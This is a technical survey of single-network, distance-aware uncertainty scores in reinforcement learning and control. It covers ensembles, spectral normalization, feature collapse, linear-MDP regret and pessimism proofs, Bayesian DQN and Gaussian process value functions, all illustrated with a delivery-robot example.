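# Single-Model Distance-Aware Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning and Control

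## Background: cheap novelty scores and the decisions they feed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. A trained agent usually does well in situations that resemble its training data but can fail badly elsewhere, so engineers want a score that rises as a situation becomes less familiar. A distance-aware score rises as an input moves away from the training data, under a stated distance measure. Engineers usually estimate uncertainty by training several separate networks, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. A single-model estimator gets its score from one network with much less computation. Whether that score can support a decision to stop or call for help depends on how distance from the data relates to error, and how error relates to harm.

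### States, values and learned models

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along pavements. Its state s describes its situation at one moment through its camera image, position, speed and battery charge. Its action a is a steering and speed command. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. After each action, the robot receives a reward r, such as +10 for a delivered parcel and −1 for each minute on the road, and enters a new state s′.

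The value function Q(s, a) is the long-run return that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead enters the sum multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies just below 1. Values at successive moments must agree with each other, and the Bellman equation states how:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

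Here E is the average over the possible rewards and next states. Learning algorithms build a training target from the right-hand side by adding the network's current estimate for the next state to a recorded reward, then move the left-hand side towards that target. Another approach is to learn a dynamics model, which predicts s′ from s and a, so that the robot can simulate a trip before driving it.

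In offline reinforcement learning the robot learns from a fixed log of past trips and cannot drive out to test an idea.

### Why offline learners overrate untried actions

Suppose the log holds thousands of trips around a park and none across its frozen pond. The value network still extrapolates a value for crossing the pond. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The error need not be positive on average to cause overestimation, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. If ten routes from a junction all have a true value of 10, and the estimates carry independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 13. The Bellman target then copies the overestimate into the values of the states that lead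 to the junction, and from there to earlier states.

A robot that learns online would try the pond, collect a bad reward and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction. Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by training two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, which only one of them had collected through its own actions. The passive agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. Even an agent that learned from a million expert steps soon began choosing non-expert actions for which it had extrapolated high values.

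### Ensembles, the costly standard

The pond is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and would shrink with more trips. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove, such as whether a pedestrian happens to step out. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability can be either kind, depending on the model class and the input features. For example, a traffic light that looks random to a robot becomes nearly predictable if the robot has a clock.

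Epistemic uncertainty matters most in offline learning. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this uncertainty should be much larger for actions outside the data, so subtracting it from the value estimate gives a conservative target.

Ensembles are the standard way to measure it. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat them as the gold standard, and five members is a common choice. For dynamics models, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used five to ten networks and saw no appreciable gain beyond ten. Value functions can need far more. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) trained N value networks, or critics, and used the lowest of their estimates, which penalizes actions on which the critics disagree. If the estimates for an action are normally distributed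 with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is roughly m − cσ, where c is about 0.6 for two critics and about 3 for 500. On a scale where 100 matches an expert, the average score across 18 simulated locomotion datasets rose from 16.2 with two critics to 84.5 with N tuned to each dataset, though one dataset took 500 critics.

Running 500 critics takes somewhat less time and memory than their number suggests, because small critics run well in parallel. On the task that used 500, An and colleagues measured 44.1 seconds per thousand training steps, against 21.4 with two critics, and 5.1 gigabytes of graphics memory, against 1.3. They also reduced the number of critics to under 50 on the same family of tasks by adding a training term that makes the critics disagree more. A year later, *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reduced the number with larger training batches. Time and memory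 become a serious problem when each member is a large network, as Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*. A robot can operate without its critics once training ends, but a rule that uses the ensemble to stop the robot on the street requires running every critic at each check.

### The single-model recipe

The best-known method for making a network distance-aware is the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP is designed to address a defect in ordinary classifiers, whose confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. If an input is far from both that boundary and every training example, the network will be confident without justification.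 Ensembles do not always fix this, since all the members can be overconfident in the same way.

The recipe first makes the hidden layers preserve distance. The hidden layers turn an input x into a list of numbers h(x), its features. In a residual network each layer adds a correction to what it receives, so that its output is x + g(x). Spectral normalization keeps the correction gentle. At every training step the algorithm estimates the largest stretching factor λ of each weight matrix W, and if λ exceeds a chosen bound c it replaces W with cW/λ. If every correction g then changes by at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1, the features obey a two-sided bound:

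L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

For n residual layers, L₁ is (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ is (1 + α)ⁿ. The right-hand inequality stops a trivial change in the input from causing a large change in the features, and the left-hand one keeps different inputs apart in feature space.

The guarantee is loose. With ten layers and α = 0.5, the network may shrink a distance about a thousandfold or stretch it 58-fold, and at α = 1 the lower limit falls to zero. The guarantee also requires features with as many dimensions as the input. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede that most practical networks break this condition by compressing their inputs. They also note that too strict a bound pushes each layer towards copying its input, which reduces accuracy. They therefore tune c on validation data and accept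 that distances are preserved only approximately.

The output layer then turns feature distance into a score. In SNGP this layer is a Gaussian process head, which returns a mean and a variance based on similarity to the training inputs. The similarity between two inputs at feature distance D is exp(−D²/2). With a single noise-free training point, the variance is 1 minus the squared similarity, which gives 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. The score therefore saturates, so a strange input and a very strange one get nearly the same score. To handle large datasets, SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed set of random features. The square root of the resulting variance has the form √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the feature-covariance score used in linear models.

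That approximation can make SNGP overconfident. In a one-dimensional example from *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), SNGP trained on a million points was confident even in a gap that held no data. The paper's own method, DUE, uses a different approximation and remained uncertain in the gap.

One simpler head measures the distance from the query's features to the nearest training features. Another fits a probability density to the training features and gives a high score where the density is low. The choice matters because the formal definition of distance awareness in the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues uses the average distance to the training data. If half the data sit at 0 and half at 10, an input at 5 has an average distance of 5, and so does every training point. The nearest-neighbour distance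 is 5 for that input and 0 for every training point.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to nearly the same features. Suppose the robot's input has two numbers, the slope of the path and the depth of water on it, and every logged trip was dry. Training does not require the network to keep the second number, so it may learn h(slope, water) = slope. A dry path at (2, 0) and a flooded one at (2, 1) then both map to 2. The inputs are a distance of 1 apart, but their features are identical, so no output layer can give them different scores. A residual layer under spectral normalization prevents this. To erase the water reading, the correction g would have to change by −1 when the water depth increases by 1, but with α = 0.5 it can change by at most 0.5.

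Collapse also happens in large networks, and it can be hard to detect from accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained Gaussian process heads on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. One model's AUROC was 0.498 without the distance constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it, while its accuracy on the familiar photographs differed much less, at 93.6% and 95.7%. A second model's AUROC was 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The network architecture changed along with the constraint, so spectral normalization may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers give a reason to expect collapse, which is that the training objective of these models contains a term that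 improves as features become more closely aligned with one another.

### Bonus, penalty and gate

An agent can use a score u(s, a) in three ways. An exploration bonus adds a multiple of u to the reward, so that the agent seeks out unfamiliar states. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), a recent example, uses value networks that also estimate their own epistemic uncertainty. A penalty subtracts a multiple of u from the reward or the value. Taking the minimum over critics does this implicitly, and the offline method DARL does it with distances. A gate stops the agent or hands control to a person or a fallback controller when u exceeds a threshold. Safety layers for control often start from a model that can supply such a score. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model that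 predicts each change of state with a mean and a variance.

Errors in the score have different effects depending on whether it serves as a bonus, a penalty or a gate. A misplaced bonus sends the robot down an uninformative street once, and the data it collects there then lower the score. A penalty has to be the right size in units of reward. If it is too large, the robot stays close to its logged behavior, and if it is too small, the robot may go onto the pond. Optimizing the policy for high values also tends to lead it to places where the penalty is wrongly small. A gate only needs the score to order states sensibly around its threshold, but it acts in real time, and each mistake either stops the robot unnecessarily or lets it continue into danger.

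Zanger and colleagues call a score myopic if it covers only the immediate prediction. Such a score can be low in a familiar state even when the chosen action leads to unfamiliar states later. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) addresses a related problem in robots that chain several skills. It attaches a variance to each skill's value estimate to detect plans that drift away from the data.

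### Distance, model error, value error and harm

Distance from the data is a property of the input and the training set. Model error is the gap between the next state that a dynamics model predicts and the real one. Value error is the gap between the estimated and the true long-run return. Harm is damage to people or property, whether or not the reward counts it. A score measures the first, and users usually care about the last. The delivery robot can meet almost any combination:

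| Situation | Distance from data | Model error | Value error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A square newly paved in bright red | large | small | small | none |
| Black ice on a familiar street | small | large | large | possible injury |
| Leaves blowing over a familiar lawn | small | large | small | none |
| A habitual shortcut along a cycle lane | small | small | small | possible injury |

The camera has recorded nothing like the red square, so the square is far from the data, but it is harmless because the wheels grip as usual. Black ice is dangerous even though it is near the data, because it looks like wet asphalt to the camera. When the robot brakes, it slides into the road and ends up far from the predicted state. With a wheel-slip sensor, the ice would be far from the data, so nearness depends on the chosen distance as well as on the street. The exact next image of the leaves is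 unpredictable, but this doesn't affect the delivery. The cycle lane is the hardest case for any uncertainty score. The log contains many such trips and the predictions are correct, but the reward covers only parcels and time, with no penalty for frightening cyclists. More data would therefore make the robot more certain without fixing the problem.

### How researchers measure success

Researchers often use rank correlation to check whether a score tracks error. They sort test inputs by score and by true error, then compare the two orders. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Wrongly assigning a low score to one patch of black ice among a thousand ordinary states barely changes this value, so a score can have a high rank correlation and still fail to flag a fatal hazard.

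AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged but would ruin a penalty based on those scores. Flagging anything the benchmark labels unfamiliar, including the red square, also raises a score's AUROC. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found in *probly*, a benchmark of uncertainty methods, that spotting unfamiliar inputs and spotting likely mistakes are different tasks. On the ImageNet photograph collection, a plain single network was highly competitive at choosing which predictions to withhold, but ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images from other sources.

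A gate operates at one threshold, so it matters what share of ordinary inputs trigger it at that threshold. This share is the false-alarm rate. A robot that checks its score ten times a second with a false-alarm rate of 1% will raise six false alarms a minute on average, though they may come in clusters. Even a score with a high AUROC can miss many unfamiliar inputs at that rate. If familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.959, a gate with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only a little over half of the unfamiliar inputs.

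For penalties the usual yardstick is D4RL, a collection of offline datasets and simulated tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released in *D4RL*. The tasks include running robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) and a robotic hand (Adroit). The datasets range from random behaviour through a half-trained "medium" policy to mixtures with expert data. The learner sees only the dataset, and the simulator then measures the return of the finished policy:

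normalized score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the reference expert, though a good policy can score above 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the HalfCheetah reference returns as −280.18 for random behaviour and 12,135 for the expert, so a return of 6,000 scores 50.6. The formula uses only return, so a policy may reach 90 with an uncertainty score that would make a poor gate.

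## Proofs for linear models: the feature-covariance penalty

Uncertainty penalties have their strongest guarantees when values are linear functions of known features. For this case, theorists have proved that a suitable multiple of the feature-covariance score, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), bounds the learner's error, and that subtracting this multiple produces an offline policy close to the best that the data allow. The same formula is easy to compute on the last layer of a neural network, but the proofs do not apply there.

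### What a linear MDP assumes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The theory usually assumes episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds H. A feature map φ(s, a) turns each state and action into a list of d numbers. The MDP is linear if, at every step,

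P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ

The learner knows φ but not μ or θ. Putting both equations into the Bellman equation shows that every policy's value is linear in the same features:

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ[θ + Σ μ(s′)V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the policy's value at the next state, and the sum runs over all next states. The bracket does not depend on s or a, so it is a single list of d weights. The learner has to estimate only those weights, however many states there are.

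An ordinary table of values is a special case, with one feature per state-action pair that equals 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Outside this case, the assumption is demanding. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that, under mild conditions, if the Bellman equation turns linear functions into linear functions for every policy, then transitions must be linear in φ. Almost any value network has a linear last layer, but this does not make the environment's transitions linear in that layer's features.

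The definition also rules out harmful feature collapse. Two state-action pairs with the same features must have the same reward and next-state probabilities, so treating them alike is correct.

### Deriving the score from ridge regression

Suppose the log holds n transitions. For each one the learner forms the Bellman target yᵢ = rᵢ + V(s′ᵢ), where V is now its own value estimate. Ridge regression then finds the weights w that minimize

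Σ (yᵢ − φᵢᵀw)² + λ‖w‖²

The λ term pulls the weights towards zero in directions where the data provide little information. The solution is

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, where Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

The matrix Λ records how much data the log holds in each direction of feature space. To see how it governs the error, suppose that yᵢ = φᵢᵀw* + εᵢ, where w* holds the true weights and the noise terms εᵢ are independent with standard deviation σ. The error at a query φ is then

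φᵀ(ŵ − w*) = φᵀΛ⁻¹Σφᵢεᵢ − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w*

The noise term has variance σ²φᵀΛ⁻¹(Λ − λI)Λ⁻¹φ, which is at most σ²φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. The other term is the bias from pulling the weights towards zero, and its size is at most √λ‖w*‖ · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The standard deviation of the noise term and the size of the bias are therefore both at most a constant times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

A Bayesian linear model leads to the same expression. Suppose the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance σ²/λ, and the noise is normal. Given the data, the weights have mean ŵ and covariance σ²Λ⁻¹, so the predicted value φᵀw has standard deviation σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is the score times the noise level.

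In the tabular case, Λ is diagonal, and its entry for a state-action pair that occurs n times is n + λ. The pair's score is therefore 1/√(n + λ), or about 1/√n. For general features, Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the query's direction.

Λ does not depend on the targets yᵢ, so two logs with identical features produce identical scores, even if the outcomes in one are much noisier.

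### A worked example

Suppose the delivery robot has two features, and its log holds 99 transitions on asphalt with features (1, 0) and one on gravel with features (0, 1). With λ = 1,

Λ = diag(99 + 1, 1 + 1) = diag(100, 2)

Asphalt scores √(1/100) = 0.10 and gravel scores √(1/2) = 0.71. The effective sample counts, 100 and 2, are each one more than the true counts because λ acts like one extra observation in each direction. A half-and-half surface with features (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.36, although the log contains no such surface.

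Now suppose a network has learned to represent any flat grey surface as (1, 0), and the robot reaches the frozen pond. Although the robot has never driven on the pond, the pond gets the same score as asphalt, 0.10. More asphalt trips make this worse by lowering the pond's score, which drops to 0.01 after 9,999 trips.

The score measures how well the data cover a direction, not how near the data are. A feature vector of (0, 0) scores 0 whatever the log contains, and (−1, 0) scores the same 0.10 as asphalt. Neither vector can occur in a linear MDP that also contains (1, 0), because next-state probabilities must sum to 1. Neural features are not constrained this way, so an unfamiliar input that barely activates the last layer can get a low score because its features are small. The difference between coverage and nearness also matters for a claimed link between this score and nearest-neighbour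 distance, discussed with the offline benchmarks.

### Optimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues used the score as an exploration bonus, as earlier work on linear bandits (problems with one decision per episode) had done. Their algorithm is called LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds). The agent plays K episodes. Before each one it works backwards from the last step to the first, fits ŵ at each step to all earlier transitions from that step, and sets

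Q(s, a) = min{ φᵀŵ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H }

It then plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest Q, and adds the new transitions to its data.

The theorem bounds the regret, the total shortfall in expected return compared with the optimal policy. If β is a suitable multiple of dH, the regret after T = KH steps is at most of order √(d³H³T) with high probability. This β and the regret bounds here and below omit logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero at a rate that does not depend on the number of states.

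The first step of the proof is to show that β times the score bounds the one-step error at every state and action. The ridge derivation above assumed independent noise, but the targets here contain V, which the learner estimated from the same data. Jin and colleagues handle this dependence by proving the bound for every value function the algorithm could produce, which requires a larger β.

Backward induction then shows that Q is never below the optimal value. At the last step there is no later value to estimate, so the bonus covers the whole error. At any earlier step, the next state's value is at least the optimal value by induction, and the bonus again covers the regression error.

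Because the estimates are optimistic, the regret of an episode is at most the gap between the estimated and true values of the agent's policy. That gap is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, plus random fluctuations that mostly cancel. The bonuses cannot stay large for long, since every visit adds to Λ. In a table with a single entry, the scores over K visits add up to roughly 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K, or about 2√K. With d features, the sum grows like √(dK). This bound on the sum holds only because the agent collects data with the policy that the bonuses lead it to choose, which an offline learner cannot do.

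### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, reversed the sign of the bonus. (Their first author is Ying Jin; the LSVI-UCB paper's is Chi Jin.) Their algorithm, PEVI, makes one backward pass through a fixed log and sets

Q̂(s, a) = φᵀŵ − β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

It clips the result to lie between 0 and the largest return still possible, and the policy takes the action with the highest Q̂.

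The main theorem covers any penalty Γ(s, a) that meets one condition. Let V̂ be the learner's value estimate for the next step. Write BV̂(s, a) for the true average of r + V̂(s′), and B̂V̂(s, a) for the learner's estimate of that average. Γ is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

|B̂V̂(s, a) − BV̂(s, a)| ≤ Γ(s, a) for all states, actions and steps at once

This requirement is much stricter than the usual tests of an uncertainty score. The inequality has to hold even for actions that are not in the log. It also depends on the size of Γ in units of reward, so a high rank correlation or AUROC cannot establish it.

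The proof compares the learned policy π̂ with the optimal policy π*. Let ι(s, a) = BV̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, a), which is positive where the learner underestimates and negative where it overestimates. If π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂, then

return of π* − return of π̂ ≤ Σ E_π*[ι] − Σ E_π̂[ι]

The sums run over the H steps, and each E averages over the states the named policy visits and the actions it takes. Without a penalty, the sum along π̂ is the problem, because π̂ tends to go where the estimates are too high and ι is negative. This effect, which the paper calls spurious correlation, also draws the offline learner onto the pond.

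A valid penalty removes it. Subtracting Γ pushes Q̂ down to or below the true average, so ι is never negative and the sum along π̂ can only reduce the loss. The underestimate is never more than 2Γ, which leaves

return of π* − return of π̂ ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[Γ(s, a)]

For a linear MDP, the paper proves that β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) meets the condition when β is a suitable multiple of dH, again up to a logarithmic factor. The bound is then 2β times the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the optimal policy's path.

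### Why only the optimal policy's coverage matters

The bound excludes actions off the optimal path because the learner never overestimates their value. The learner underestimates actions with little data, but this does harm only when it leads the learner to pass over a good action.

Suppose a robot must choose once among 51 routes. One good route has an expected reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the log. Fifty poor routes have an expected reward of 0 and appear once each. Every observation has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the fifty poor-route observations is about 2.2 on average, so a learner that picks the route with the highest observed average almost always picks a poor one. Subtracting a penalty of 3/√n from each average, where n is the number of times the route appears, lowers the good route to about 0.7 and the highest poor route to about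 −0.8. With a probability of about 87%, all 51 observed averages are within their penalties of the expected rewards. In that case, choosing the route with the highest penalized average loses at most 2 × 3/√100 = 0.6 in expected reward relative to the good route. A poor route would lose 1, so the robot must have picked the good one.

More trips on the poor routes would not lower the bound of 0.6. If the log instead held one trip on the good route and 100 on each poor one, the bound would rise to 6 and guarantee nothing.

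Jin, Yang and Wang proved that no offline algorithm can fully avoid this limit. For every such algorithm, there is some linear MDP and dataset on which the expected ratio of its loss to the score summed along the optimal path is at least a fixed constant. Their upper bound is therefore the best possible except for the factor β. When the log covers the optimal path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of logged episodes, so halving the loss takes four times as many episodes. The learned policy can also outperform the one that collected the data, because poor actions in the log do not increase the bound, even when they are common.

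The same proof works with any other policy in place of π*, so PEVI nearly matches the return of every policy that the log covers well. The guarantee concerns only return, so it does not rule out a shortcut along the cycle lane, which has a small penalty if the log covers it well. The theorem also does not provide a threshold for a gate. A valid Γ bounds the error of a one-step value estimate, but an engineer would still have to work out how large an error makes it dangerous to continue.

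### Which assumptions fail with a neural network

The proofs assume that φ is fixed before the data arrive, but a value network learns its features from the same data and changes them at every training step. A matrix Λ computed from earlier features therefore doesn't match the network's current ones. Training can also give the pond the same features as asphalt, in which case no β chosen from the asphalt data makes the penalty reliable.

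Linearity fails too, though the regret analysis can accommodate small departures from it. Jin, Wang and colleagues also analysed an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within a distance ζ of a linear model. The regret gains a term of order ζdHT, which grows in proportion to time, and β has to increase with the number of episodes k, eventually like √k. In a direction that the agent visits in every episode, the score falls like 1/√k, so the bonus levels off near a multiple of ζH√d. The approximation also has to hold at every state and action, including unfamiliar ones without data to check it. Jin, Yang and Wang relax linearity by replacing φ with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and can correspond to infinitely many features. Their penalty has the form of a Gaussian process's standard deviation, but they still have to choose the kernel in advance.

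The size of the penalty is another obstacle. For LSVI-UCB, *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an explicit value:

β = 78dH√log(2dT/δ)

With 10 features, 10 steps per episode, a million steps in total and δ = 0.05, β is about 35,000. Even if all 100,000 episodes had visited the same feature vector of length 1, the bonus there would still be about 110, although no return can exceed 10. The theorem needs a much smaller δ, which makes β even larger. Jin, Yang and Wang lower the order of β from dH to √d · H by using a separate part of the log for each step, but this leaves each regression with only 1/H of the episodes. In practice, engineers tune β for performance, and the proof that the penalty meets the quantifier condition then no longer applies.

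Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in a linear MDP the spread of an ensemble of value functions estimates the feature-covariance penalty, up to scale. When they trained neural ensembles offline, however, subtracting the spread from the targets of logged transitions did not control the values of unfamiliar actions. In a linear model, the λ term controls these values by pulling them towards zero in every direction without data, but the corresponding term for network weights was not enough. They therefore added actions from the current policy to the training data and lowered their target values in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement. In the linear theory, these extra points serve the same purpose as λI.

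### Bayesian DQN, a neural case

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in a game's screen images and outputs a value for each possible action. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, kept the hidden layers of a standard variant, double DQN, and replaced its last layer with Bayesian linear regression. The last hidden layer provides 512 features. For each action, the weights have the covariance

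Cov = (ΦΦᵀ/σ_ε² + I/σ²)⁻¹

Φ holds the features of stored transitions in which the agent took that action, σ_ε sets the noise level, and σ sets the width of the prior. The posterior covariance of the action's weights is σ_ε²Λ⁻¹ with λ = σ_ε²/σ². The standard deviation of the action's value is therefore σ_ε times the feature-covariance score.

The agent uses this uncertainty through Thompson sampling. It draws one set of weights from the distribution, acts as if they were correct for about 1,000 steps, and then draws again. The estimated value of an action with a high score varies widely between draws, so the agent sometimes tries it. This adds little computation, since the algorithm only has to invert a 512 × 512 matrix occasionally.

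The paper supports the idea with a regret bound for fixed features in which the optimal value is linear. The bound grows like d√T over T episodes, but it can grow exponentially with the episode length H because it contains a product of up to H − 1 factors. The neural version departs further from the theory because its features are not fixed. The network updates them every four steps, but the agent recomputes the covariance only every 100,000 steps. By the end of each interval, the features have been updated 25,000 times since the covariance was computed.

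The researchers chose σ = 0.001 and σ_ε = 1, which set the scale of the uncertainty, by trial on one game, Assault. With these values, the formula as written gives λ = 1,000,000, while each update uses 100,000 stored transitions. The data therefore outweigh the prior only in directions where the features are large. The covariance also treats the training targets as ordinary noisy observations, so it omits uncertainty about the next state's value.

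On 15 Atari games, Bayesian DQN outscored double DQN in every game after the same number of steps, by a median factor of 2.9. Part of the gap arose because the baseline's scores included its random exploratory moves. In Pong, the baseline's score rose from 18.8 to the maximum of 21 when the researchers almost eliminated those moves. Against published double DQN scores, which include hardly any random moves but come from agents trained for longer, the median factor is 1.8, with ties in two games. Bayesian DQN also used a learning rate ten times higher, at which double DQN deteriorated. The results suggest that the method explores well, but game scores are weak evidence of whether its variance tracks value error. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that replaces the Bayesian update with maximum-likelihood estimates of the mean and covariance. This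 variant learned but did not perform very well.

In an appendix on safety, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar suggest that if two actions have the same mean, the one with the larger variance may be less safe. That variance is epistemic, so it leaves out the spread of individual outcomes. If the log contains thousands of examples of a gamble between a quick delivery and a crash, the variance is low because the average is well known, even though any one attempt could end in a crash.

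### What newer theory has tightened

The original result remains a standard reference, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) restates the LSVI-UCB algorithm and its theorem with the same assumptions. Later work has mainly improved the rates. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reduced the regret bound from order √(d³H⁴K), the earlier bound written in episodes, to order d√(H³K). With 10 features and 10 steps, this is a tenfold improvement. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The improvement comes from giving noisier transitions less weight in the regression.

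*Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) proves a regret bound that depends on how random the environment is. If transitions are deterministic, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The result also cuts a fixed start-up term from d⁷H⁸ to d⁵H⁴. With d = 10 features and H = 10 steps per episode, the term drops from 10¹⁵ to 10⁹. Regret cannot exceed 10 per episode in this case, so even the improved bound is uninformative for roughly the first 100 million episodes.

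*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) extends efficient, rate-optimal guarantees to discounted problems with no fixed end, which are closer to how practitioners train agents. Linear models need very large bonuses in poorly explored states. When the bonus is very large, the algorithm gradually replaces the value estimate with a fixed optimistic maximum, which keeps values from growing without limit.

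Both the 2025 and the 2026 results assume that the learner knows φ. Moulin and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2020 to 2024 on unknown features, but their guarantee does not cover a network that learns its features during training.

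## Exact inference: Gaussian process value functions and dynamics models

The linear theory works only if someone supplies the right features in advance. A Gaussian process (GP) instead needs a kernel k(s, s′), which here specifies how strongly the values of two states should correlate before any data arrive. Given the kernel, the noise level and the data, matrix algebra yields a mean and a variance at every state. The inference is exact because this calculation involves no approximation, but the results can still be misleading if the kernel is badly chosen.

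### Learning a value that nobody observes

Ordinary GP regression needs noisy measurements of the function it fits, but a robot never measures a value. It records rewards, and the Bellman equation ties each reward to the difference between two values. Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003), in *Bayes Meets Bellman*, built a model on this relation, now known as Gaussian process temporal-difference learning (GPTD):

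r = V(s) − γV(s′) + noise

V(s) is the value of following a fixed policy from s. For a whole path, the equations stack into r = HV + N. Each row of H has a 1 in the column of the current state and −γ in the column of the next one. Let K hold the kernel values between all visited states, k(s) those between a query s and the visited states, and Σ the covariance of the noise. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior is

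mean = k(s)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹r

variance = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹Hk(s)

If the kernel is φ(s)ᵀφ(s′) and the noise terms are independent with equal variance, this variance is the noise variance times the squared feature-covariance score, except that the matrix Λ sums over the differences φ(s) − γφ(s′) instead of the features. A state's value can therefore remain uncertain even if the log contains many visits to that state, because those transitions only constrain the difference between its value and the discounted value of the next state.

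### A two-state example

Suppose the delivery robot drives once from a gate (state 1) to a crossing (state 2) and receives a reward of 1. The two values have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, γ is 0.9, and the noise variance is 0.1. Before the trip, the variance of the reward is 1 + 0.81 + 0.1 = 1.91. Afterwards,

V(1) has mean 1/1.91 = 0.52 and variance 1 − 1/1.91 = 0.48

V(2) has mean −0.9/1.91 = −0.47 and variance 1 − 0.81/1.91 = 0.58

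The crossing's estimated value has become negative although nothing bad happened there. A reward of 1 suggests that V(1) is high or that V(2) is low, so the model raises its estimate of V(1) and lowers its estimate of V(2). The errors in these estimates have a correlation of 0.90, so the estimates are probably both too high or both too low.

We now add the end of the trip to the log. The robot delivers its parcel at the crossing and receives a final reward of 1, which adds the equation r = V(2) + noise. The variances drop to 0.15 and 0.09. State 1 loses more than two-thirds of its remaining variance without a second visit. The distance to the nearest training state is zero at both states before and after, so a nearest-neighbour score would not change.

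| What the log contains | Mean of V(1) | Variance of V(1) | Mean of V(2) | Variance of V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1, no ending | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.47 | 0.58 |
| The same, then an ending with reward 1 | 1.55 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| The same, then an ending with reward −100 | −68.9 | 0.15 | −85.3 | 0.09 |

### Why the variance ignores a crash

In the last row the trip ends in a crash, but the variances are the same as for a successful delivery. With a fixed kernel and fixed noise, the variance depends only on which transitions the log contains. Like the feature-covariance score, it does not depend on the outcomes.

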